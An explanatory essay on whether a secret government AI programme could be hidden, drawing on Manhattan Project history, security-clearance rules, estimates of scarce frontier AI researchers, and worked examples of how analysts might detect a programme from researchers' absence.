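# Can an advanced technology programme be kept secret? Scarce researchers and the costs of secrecy

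## What a secret programme must hide, and what hiding costs

A secret programme is an organised effort to build a technology while hiding the programme's existence, aim or results from outsiders. Governments have run secret programmes to build bombs, spy planes and code-breaking machines, and companies run milder versions whenever they hide a product during development. Both kinds of programme need skilled people, knowledge, equipment and money. Outsiders can notice all of these, and most ways of hiding them slow the work.

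One reason people ask about secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposal made to the US Congress in November 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) had as its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental task. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which would give AI equipment national priority as a defence supply. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare". The recommendation did not mention secrecy, and a programme that Congress debates and funds in the open could hardly hide its existence. But the original Manhattan Project was secret, so anyone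 who proposes a new one has to say whether it would be secret too.

Other people ask whether a programme can be kept secret because they want to detect one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could enforce an international halt on research towards superintelligent AI, including against a state running its own covert Manhattan Project.

### Hidden existence and hidden contents

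A programme can hide its existence, so that outsiders do not know it is there, or only its contents, so that they know of it but not what it does or has achieved. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) calls the first kind of secret "deep" and the second "shallow", terms he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele.

Hiding the existence of a secret also protects its contents, because people don't look for a secret they don't know about. Once they know it exists, they can decide whether finding it out is worth the effort. Hiding a secret's existence is therefore more valuable than hiding only its contents, but it is also much harder.

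Pozen treats deep and shallow as the ends of a scale. A government secret's place on it depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. It also depends on how broadly the secret is described, since hardly any secret is deep if described generally enough. This limits what anyone can claim about "secret AI programmes". Nobody would be surprised to learn that a large state works on advanced AI, but the state could hide a particular project, how big it is, or how far ahead it has got.

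The US military has made this scale into a formal system. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) defines a special access programme as a set of safeguards stricter than those normal for information at the same level of classification, with access limited to the minimum number of people necessary. Officials may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is classified. "Waived" programmes are more secret still. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they are exempt from the normal reports to Congress, so only eight senior members of the defence committees may be told of them.

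### Hidden from whom

As those rules imply, organisers can hide a programme's existence from one audience and only its contents from another. The four audiences that matter most are the public, the legislature, commercial rivals and foreign intelligence services. An angry public can make a programme politically impossible, a legislature can cut off its money, a rival company can copy the work or hire away the staff, and a foreign state can steal the results, sabotage the project or start a bigger one.

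A secret programme is hard to hide from a legislature that controls its funding. *10 USC 119* bars the Pentagon from starting a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees. Even when the Secretary of Defense waives part of the usual reporting, the chair and the senior minority member of each committee still get the information. An American military programme hidden entirely from Congress would therefore be illegal, which would give everyone inside it an extra reason to talk. Pozen makes a related point with an imagined CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Intelligence officers who share a background and a habit of secrecy may keep the plot quiet for a long time. Briefing a few Justice Department lawyers barely changes the number of people who know, but it makes the secret much less safe, because their job is to enforce the law and they may object and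 take their objections to other officials.

Commercial rivals usually know that a programme exists. AI companies announce their models and sell access to them, so they try to hide how they made them. They cannot fully hide even that, because customers can train a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Secrets are even harder to keep from foreign intelligence services. The same article describes agencies with upwards of 1,000 staff, who can spend years on one target, recruiting insiders, tampering with hardware and reading a building's electromagnetic emissions while their hackers attack its networks.

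The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the most cited case both for and against the possibility of keeping a large secret. It formally began on 13 August 1942, when the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, according to Arcadia Publishing's *The Manhattan Project*. Employment peaked 22 months later at 125,310, according to project personnel records cited in the historian Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Because workers kept leaving, he estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or about one American in 250. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the cost by the end of the war at $2.2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. More than 80% of the money went to building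 and running the plants that made the bombs' nuclear explosive, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*. The public learned of the project on 6 August 1945, a week short of three years after it began, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project employed half a million people and was kept secret from the public, but not from Soviet intelligence, which had informants inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Both people who believe large secrets can be kept and people who doubt it therefore cite the project as evidence.

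### What the work consumes, and the traces it leaves

An advanced programme first needs skilled people, who are hard to hide because they have careers, families and former colleagues. Peak headcount understates how many people might talk, because workers leave and take what they have learned with them. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, turned over at an average of 20% a month, and the whole wartime bomb project employed nearly four times as many people over its course as at its peak. But headcount is only a rough guide to how many people hold the secret, since most of these workers had little to tell. Los Alamos and its related sites, where the scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most, and Wellerstein mentions construction workers who died in site accidents without knowing that they were working on atomic energy.

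Even vetting recruits leaves a trace. Before someone gets a US security clearance, which allows them to see classified information, investigators may interview their friends, acquaintances and relatives, who then know that the person is wanted for sensitive work. For AI, Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could look for signs of hiring in financial records and talk to researchers and people close to them.

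Researchers also need knowledge from outside. Reading other people's papers leaves almost no trace, but asking questions, going to conferences and publishing leave many. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. He adds that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so even a project hidden from outsiders may have records that an inspector with a warrant could find.

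Equipment and power leave the most physical evidence. Factories, power lines and cooling systems are large and fixed in place, and somebody has to supply them. Chips are the main bottleneck in the AI supply chain because a handful of manufacturers make all the most advanced ones. Those manufacturers can also see much of what their customers have designed.

Secret spending is easier to hide in a larger budget. The atomic bomb cost less than 1% of a war budget, at a time when large unexplained military spending was normal. At its peak the project took 0.4% of US economic output, which Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, convert to about $122 billion a year today. That would be very hard to hide in a peacetime budget. Suppliers' accounts could also expose a secret programme. Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the value of all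 the AI hardware in the country largely from the revenue of one company, the chip designer Nvidia. A foreign analyst could make a similar estimate, and might wonder about a large block of chips with no known owner.

### How developers build a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Each model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce it in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights slightly at each step so that the model gets better at predicting the data. They measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. Berg and Ho put the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest they knew of in July 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶.

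The training run comes late in the process. First a researcher has an idea, perhaps a change to the model's internal structure or a better way of choosing the data, and tries it on a small model. This takes little equipment. Scher reports an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the innovations that went into two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip). The corresponding threshold in total computation is around 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/400,000 of Grok 3's training run. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that would reliably find them all, though he did not study that question in detail.

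But small experiments are not enough. Practitioners report that many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and research that Scher cites found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations varies with scale. So developers repeat promising experiments on increasingly large models, and do "derisking runs" to find out what will break before they commit to the full training run. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer, and far more human effort, than OpenAI had expected.

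By one calculation, a government that pooled most of the AI chips in the United States could have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. These would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Nobody could hide the existence of such a project from satellites or from people living nearby. But this is an upper bound on what pooling could achieve, and a programme meant only to keep level with the leading companies would need much less.

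Outsiders can therefore see almost nothing while researchers are developing ideas and testing them on a few chips, but they can see a great deal by the time of the main training run. Even then, they see a data centre and not what its chips are computing. A company that already runs large data centres for its customers could probably train an extra model without constructing a new building. Scher calls chips and data centres the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but many organisations own them for ordinary reasons, whereas a plutonium plant has no such innocent explanation.

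A spy can steal an AI developer's finished product by copying a file, a problem the bomb-makers did not have. A model's weights are the result of the whole training run and fit on a few terabytes of storage, whereas a spy who stole the plans for the bomb still had to build the plants.

### The trade-off

More people speed the work and raise the risk of exposure. More barriers lower the risk and slow the work.

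Pozen gives two reasons why the risk of exposure grows with the number of insiders. Each extra insider is one more person who might talk, on purpose or by accident. Insiders also have to communicate with each other, which gives outsiders more to intercept. If each person has a fixed chance of giving the secret away each year, every hire and every month of delay makes exposure more likely.

The barriers that protect a secret also slow the work and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. A standard US government background check can take months or even years. By one count, based on where researchers took their first degrees, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and an American programme might be unable to clear many of them. Dividing staff into groups with little contact between them slows the exchange of ideas. Isolated sites also put people off. Dean Ball, a policy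 researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would go to work for a startup instead. At Hanford, 13% of the construction workers who resigned blamed the working conditions and another 7% blamed the living conditions. Replacing them increased the number of people who had been inside the site.

The burden of secrecy depends on what the organisers want to hide. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, argues that even the strictest protection for a model's weights would burden only a small group, because most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to them. Hiding the laboratory's existence, rather than just the contents of its work, means restricting every employee, including those who never work with the weights.

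A secret programme is feasible if it finishes before anyone able to stop it has found out and had time to act. The American bomb project survived exposure because the Soviet Union, which learned a great deal about it, had no means of preventing it. A company that broke the law to train a forbidden model, by contrast, might have to stop within days of discovery. Extra staff and money can speed up the work only to a point, since scaling experiments have to happen one after another, and the secret has to last at least as long as they take.

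For AI, secrecy may have to continue after the model is trained. Nevo says that there is at present no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. A government that trained a model in secret and wanted to use it widely would therefore still have to protect the weights.

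## How few researchers there are, and how many a secret programme could hire

A government that wanted to build a frontier model in secret would first need people who know how to do it. Estimates of how many such people exist range from under 150 to tens of millions, mainly because they cover different kinds of people.

### How many people could do the work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and several colleagues, has the fullest set of counts. They added up the contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2, a total of 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and some others don't give enough detail to count, so they rounded up to about 5,000 technical staff at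 the top AI companies.

They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. They cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. That is one executive's guess, but Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, also estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale.

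The largest counts are much less useful to a recruiter. The figure of about a million people at AI hardware companies includes Samsung's entire workforce, most of whom have nothing to do with AI chips. According to the draft treaty, the crucial researchers at these companies may number only a few thousand. The figure of tens of millions includes people who have taken an online course in machine learning.

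| Estimate | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | People Luan would trust with a giant computing budget | Draft treaty |
| A few hundred | People able to build frontier systems at scale | Mealha |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff at the top AI companies | Draft treaty |
| Tens of thousands | Researchers relevant to frontier development | Scher |
| About 70,000 | People who attend the top AI conferences | Draft treaty |
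| About 1 million | All employees of the main AI hardware companies | Draft treaty |
| Up to tens of millions | People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Draft treaty |

Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. But he is asking whom a treaty inspector would have to watch, and an inspector should count generously, because missing a dangerous researcher is worse than watching a harmless one. Someone recruiting for a secret programme has to count more strictly, so the relevant numbers are probably the 5,000 or so people who already do this work and the few hundred who could lead it.

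### Why the best few matter more than the total

Most of the people in the larger counts could do useful work on a small model. The work gets harder when experiments become expensive, because somebody has to decide which of the ideas that worked on a few chips deserve a large trial, and what to do when a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars starts to go wrong. Few people have ever made those decisions, and a programme that hired none of them would have to learn from its own mistakes.

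Companies' pay offers suggest that they, too, consider these people rare. In *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claims that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The article also mentions another offer said to exceed $1 billion. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cites a Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. According to Reuters, OpenAI offered a few top researchers $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity not to leave for a rival. These figures call for some caution because they come largely from competitors and unnamed sources. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that when Wired reported that Meta was paying up to $300 million over four years, a Meta spokesman called such statements false.

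Even if every figure is right, high pay is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and a researcher's good judgement makes that spending 1% more productive. She is worth $100 million a year to the company. If the next candidate would make it only 0.5% more productive, the company should be willing to pay her up to $50 million a year more than the other candidate, even though the two are almost equally good. Small differences in skill can therefore lead to enormous pay gaps when budgets are enormous. Pay also rises because companies bid against each other, and because hiring a rival's best researcher hurts the rival.

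Altman describes the bidding as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" will find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. But he also thinks that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could do this kind of work, and that some companies have decided to chase "a few shiny names". He was losing staff to those companies when he said this, so he had a reason to play down the importance of star researchers. Still, he may well be right that many people have the talent and that companies pay for those who have already proved themselves.

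Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further and argue that the companies are wasting their money, because teams do the most consequential science. Their main evidence is that papers by larger groups are cited more. This counts against the lone genius, but it doesn't show that a large team can do without experienced leaders. Contributor lists are a better guide to how many people are needed. DeepSeek-V3 has 199 named authors and Kimi K2 has 168, so a couple of hundred competent people, properly led, can apparently produce a model close to the frontier.

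A secret programme also has reason to recruit well-known researchers because it has trouble finding anyone else. An open company can advertise, set tests and hire hundreds of promising but unknown people to see who does well, whereas a secret programme has to choose people before contacting them, mostly by public reputation. Governments are badly placed to make that choice. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, the legal research organisation LawAI finds that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates. They can't always rely on qualifications either, since some of the best AI researchers have no advanced degree.

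### Citizenship

Nationality is the first limit on whom an American government programme could hire. Only US citizens can get a security clearance, although agencies can grant foreigners limited access by other means. LawAI notes that immigrants make up a large share of top AI talent in the United States.

AI Frontiers takes its count of Chinese researchers from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. MacroPolo found that 38% of top researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States.

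First degrees are a rough guide to citizenship, because many people who came to America as graduate students have since become citizens, and some foreigners take their first degree there. The data are also four years old. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the number of new graduates in AI-related subjects was growing faster in China than in America, so the Chinese share of the talent may have risen since.

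The government could relax the rule, as it has in wartime, but recent policy has gone the other way. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for all customers, the Associated Press reported. Officials who worry about foreigners using a model would probably worry more about letting them build a secret one.

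### The background check

Citizens then have to wait for a clearance. Defence contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for the lower Secret level, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The Top Secret wait includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision.

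Earlier figures are lower, but they exclude the slowest 10% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, for the fastest 90%. So the process isn't necessarily getting slower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows investigations for high-risk posts, including Top Secret ones, falling from 157 days to 60, also for the fastest 90%. Most of the delay now comes from officials deciding what to do with the results.

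Clearance for advanced work would take longer still, because access to "sensitive compartmented information", the category that covers much intelligence material, needs a further review. LawAI puts the total at six months or more, and often a year or more.

According to the Performance Accountability Council, about 80% of the workers the government vets can start on a preliminary decision while the full check continues. But only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes vetting for jobs with no access to secrets. Experts told LawAI that some agencies put so many restrictions on staff with interim clearances that they can do little useful work.

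A programme could instead hire people who already have clearances. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in the government's continuous checks for new problems among cleared people. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can still halt a move to a special access programme. Very few of these staff can have trained a frontier model, but they could fill many of the programme's ordinary engineering and security jobs. Long waits for clearance would then mainly affect the researchers.

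During this delay, a researcher who has agreed to join must spend eight months in her old job without telling colleagues why she is turning down other offers, and some recruits will change their minds.

### Drugs and company shares

Past drug use disqualifies some people who would otherwise get a security clearance, and puts others off applying. Most US states have now legalised marijuana in at least some contexts, but it remains a problem for a federal clearance. Some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook use from more than a few years ago. Agencies can grant waivers, but LawAI finds no consistent standard for them. LawAI expects the rules to matter most in places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common and many AI researchers live.

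Researchers' shares in AI companies can also create a conflict of interest. The companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in promises of shares that arrive over several years. US criminal law forbids a government employee to take a substantial part in any matter that would directly affect her financial interests. A researcher with $20 million of OpenAI shares could hardly help run a government programme competing with OpenAI unless she sold them. Promised shares count as a financial interest from the moment she receives the promise, even if she can't yet sell them.

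The government can hire people as "special government employees", who face fewer restrictions and may keep an outside salary, but only if the agency expects to need them for no more than 130 days in a year. That is far too little time for a programme lasting several years. These employees are still barred from taking part in matters that affect their own finances.

Using contractors is a better way around the conflict-of-interest rules for government employees, which generally don't apply to a contractor's staff. A private company running the programme could hire researchers and let them keep their shares. In the Manhattan Project, contractors ran major sites: the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. Shares could still deter researchers from joining, because those who leave their employer early usually lose any shares they haven't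 yet earned.

### Would they agree to work in secret?

Scientists like to publish, and several economists have tried to measure how much. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the different job offers that the same biologists had received and found that employers who let scientists take part in open research offered less money. A simple comparison of jobs would hide this trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Schneier puts the difference in pay at roughly 20% for industry research jobs that allow publication.

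Researchers vary widely around this average. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach surveyed science and engineering doctoral students for *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), and found that some would want a large pay rise to give up publishing while others would want little or nothing. A secret programme can recruit from the second group. Even a 20% rise is small next to the offers of 2025, and any well-funded programme could afford it if that were all it took.

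Apple found that money was not always enough to recruit AI researchers. For years it stopped its researchers from publishing, and it had a reputation for struggling to hire them. In December 2016 its head of AI research announced that they would be allowed to publish. Apple was competing for them with Google and Facebook, which published a great deal at the time.

Frontier companies are much more secretive now and disclose little about how they train their best models. People still compete to work there, so the leading AI researchers of 2026 have mostly accepted some secrecy already. But they haven't accepted working without public credit. GPT-5's methods are secret, yet its announcement credits 470 people by name. A programme that hides its existence can't credit its staff publicly, and they may have nothing to show a future employer for several years of work.

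Some people will also object to what the programme is for. In 2018 several thousand Google employees, a small minority of its staff, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But a small 2020 survey by Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most of the American AI professionals who responded were neutral or positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects.

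Both findings are old, and a secret programme to build the world's most powerful AI might divide people quite differently. The purpose of the work probably matters more to researchers than the customer does. Anthropic has raised concerns about how the US military would use its AI, but it also worked with US intelligence agencies to look for weaknesses in secure government systems, the Associated Press reported. A researcher might likewise help to defend a network but refuse to help build a weapon. This is a problem for a secret programme, which can't explain its purpose to people until they have agreed to join or at least been cleared.

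### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 suitable researchers work in the United States, and an American government programme applies each filter in turn. The first share below is based on data, using where researchers took their first degrees as a proxy for citizenship, and the other four are assumptions. The last column starts from Luan's 150, generously assuming that all of them work in the United States.

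| Filter | Share who pass | Basis | Left from 10,000 | Left from 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizenship | 37% | MacroPolo | 3,700 | 56 |
| Background check | 90% | Assumed | 3,330 | 50 |
| Drug-use rules | 80% | Assumed | 2,664 | 40 |
| Company shares | 70% | Assumed | 1,865 | 28 |
| Willing to work in secret | 20% | Assumed | 373 | 6 |

Under these assumptions the programme could hire 373 people, or about one in 27 researchers. That's more people than the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists as authors. But only six of them would come from the top 150.

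The citizenship requirement removes the most people, 6,300, partly because it is applied first. Unwillingness removes a larger share of those it is applied to, 80% against 63%, but the 80% is a guess. If only 5% were willing, the programme would get 93 people instead of 373, and if half were willing it would get 932. The error in the citizenship figure matters less. If half of the 10,000 were citizens, the total would rise to 504.

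The calculation also wrongly treats the filters as independent. If the people with the most valuable shares are also the least willing to leave, the two filters partly remove the same people, and the final number should be higher. But naturalised citizens with family abroad may pass the background check less often than the rate in the table.

The last line is a further problem because the programme can look up many people's nationality without telling them, but can't find out whether they are willing without asking. To get its 373 recruits, it would have to approach 1,865 people, and the 1,492 who declined would know at least that somebody had tried to hire them for something secret. Using a cover story or starting with friends of people already inside would reduce the number who learn something, but a vague cover story makes the job less attractive, and those friends are a smaller pool.

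### Secret laboratories that did find staff

Governments have staffed secret laboratories many times, and with some of the best scientists alive, which might seem to count against this argument. The US National Security Agency has for decades employed many mathematicians who can publish little of their work. Los Alamos persuaded leading physicists to move their families to a fenced town in the New Mexico mountains and to tell nobody what they were doing.

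Los Alamos recruited during a world war, when many scientists, some of them refugees from the Nazis, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The problem was also one of the most interesting in physics, and working in secret brought them closer to their colleagues, because so many of the people they wanted to talk to worked there too. An AI programme might be able to offer a similar motive if a rival state seemed close to a dangerous breakthrough. It could also offer more computing power than any company, which for many researchers would matter more than the right to publish. Pay is not everything to them. One researcher told Reuters that he could have had a better-paid job than the one he took.

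The Manhattan Project also ignored citizenship, the filter that excludes the most researchers in the table. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, was an Italian citizen, and for most of 1942 the US government classed him as an enemy alien. A strict citizenship rule would have kept him out. It would also have kept out Fuchs, the Soviet informant, who was a German refugee who had become British. But it would have let in Theodore Hall, another physicist who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, because he was a New Yorker.

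The cost would not prevent a programme of that size either. Paying 100 leading researchers $50 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about 4% of the $122 billion that Berg and Ho give as the modern equivalent of annual spending on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Such salaries would not fit the civil service pay scale, but a contractor could pay them.

In the worked example, if urgency raised the willing share from 20% to 80%, the programme could hire nearly 1,500 people, far more than it is likely to need, but only 22 of the top 150. Even if every eligible person agreed to come, it would get only 28 of the 150, because the other filters rule out the rest. To hire a few dozen of the very best, it would therefore have to break some of the government's own rules as well as inspire people. If it used contractors to get round the conflict-of-interest rules and waived the rules on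 drugs and citizenship, but kept the background check, it could choose from 135 of the 150 and would need about a quarter of them to say yes.

A secret programme might manage with fewer people if AI systems took over some of the work of experienced researchers. But it would face much fiercer competition for staff than Los Alamos did in 1943, when physicists who refused to go there could not join a better-paying startup working on the same problem. If it hired a quarter of the best-known people in the field, it would also have to explain their absence.

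## Whether the absence of well-known researchers gives a programme away

Leading AI researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and announce when they change jobs. If a secret programme took several dozen of them full time, other people might notice their absence. People on internet forums have argued from this that no such programme exists. They say the top researchers are all still visibly in their jobs, so no government can have gathered them at a military site.

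The absence of well-known researchers would give a programme away only if the programme had to take such people out of view and an observer could distinguish their absence from ordinary comings and goings. The history of the atomic bomb is the best available test, because a Soviet physicist did infer a secret programme from missing publications.

### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or undergo fission, when a neutron hits it. If each fission released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from Germany. When he raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart (1976), in *Scientists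 with a secret*, reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters, cables and interviews.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission. Szilard warned him about bombs and said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. No cable came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission experiments but didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

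German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia University group's papers. At the end of the month Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers.

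Joliot-Curie refused, cabling that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work was harmless, and Joliot-Curie answered that he favoured publishing now. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead, but Weart quotes the cables. The French also had reasons they left out of the cables. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the pact, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. If somebody else published first, they might lose the credit and with it the money to develop nuclear power.

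In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and warned their governments. Leo Szilard's plan to keep such results unpublished needed every capable laboratory to agree, and it failed because the Paris group refused.

American physicists did stop publishing a year later, when Germany was overrunning France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to which journal editors sent possibly sensitive papers, and it decided which to withhold. Breit expected to publish these eventually, with their original dates, so that the physicists who wrote them would get credit. The government did not order this. Physicists had already withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German scientists measured this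 wrongly, gave up on carbon and never got enough of the scarce heavy water they used instead. Withholding papers therefore protected the contents of the American work, but it also gave outsiders a clue that the work existed.

### What Flyorov could tell from the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. According to an account quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, the lack of any American response to his discovery also made the Soviets suspicious. In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union start its own programme.

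He was right, and very early. Smyth puts all American contracts for uranium research up to November 1941 at about $300,000. When Flyorov wrote his letter, there was no plutonium plant for a spy to find, and the Army did not set up the Manhattan Engineer District until four months later.

But it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists told their government that a bomb was feasible. Soviet spies could therefore tell Stalin what foreigners were doing behind the secrecy that Flyorov had inferred.

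He also couldn't tell how large the hidden work was. German physicists had stopped publishing too, and he took this to mean that they were also building a bomb. They did have a uranium project, but Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA article declassified in 1994, describes its official backing as "paltry", and it never achieved a chain reaction. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who worked on the British bomb project, got a better idea of its size by checking where German physicists were teaching. He told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that a German journal listed the physics lectures at every university each semester. Practically all the German physicists were still in their normal places, lecturing on their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or America would have looked very different.

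Even in those countries, an absent physicist was weak evidence of a bomb, because the war had scattered scientists across many projects. By November 1941 the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars, at least about ten times the total for uranium. A physicist who had disappeared from a university was therefore much more likely to be working on radar than on a bomb. Smyth says that war work soon cut the number of papers reaching the censorship committee almost to nothing, so physicists might have stopped publishing on fission even without the committee. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because its physicists were busy with the war. Flyorov's inference was better than a guess mainly because the American papers had stopped in the summer of 1940, when the United States was still at peace.

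An AI programme in peacetime would not have the excuse of war for dozens of missing researchers. Their absence could still go unnoticed if enough other researchers were away for ordinary reasons.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst keeps a list of 2,000 well-known AI researchers. She counts someone as silent if they go a year without a paper, a public talk or an announced job. In a normal year 10% of them fall silent, because they become managers, have children or join companies that don't let them publish, so she expects 200. A secret programme then takes 50 people from the list. About five of these would have fallen silent anyway, so the total rises by 45 to 245.

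If people fall silent independently and the 10% rate is exactly right, the standard deviation of the count is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 13. An excess of 45 is more than three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 1,000 years, so the analyst would be right to suspect something.

In practice she doesn't know the rate exactly. If it drifts between 8% and 12% from year to year, the expected counts look like this:

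| Normal rate of silence | Silent without the programme | Silent with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 160 | 206 |
| 10% | 200 | 245 |
| 12% | 240 | 284 |

A count of 245 could now result from a programme in an average year, or from a year with no programme when many people happened to change jobs. If every rate between 8% and 12% is equally likely, the standard deviation doubles to about 27, and the excess of 45 is only 1.7 standard deviations. Watching more people makes the programme harder to detect. On a list of 20,000, a drift of two percentage points would move the count by 400, while the programme would still add only 45.

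She would do better to look at small groups. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 specialise in keeping a training run going on many thousands of chips, and the programme takes 15 of them. About 20 of the 60 then fall silent, instead of the six or seven she would otherwise expect. Even at the 12% rate, the chance of 20 or more is below one in 50,000. She would have to check many specialities, and some would look odd by luck. But if she divided her whole list into 33 groups of about this size, the chance that any reached 20 would still be below one in 1,000.

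The same method works for places, as the Manhattan Project's organisers seem to have understood. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that scientists leaving Princeton for Los Alamos were told not to buy their train tickets at Princeton's small station, where a run of tickets to Albuquerque would look suspicious. Feynman bought his there anyway, reasoning that everyone else would buy theirs elsewhere.

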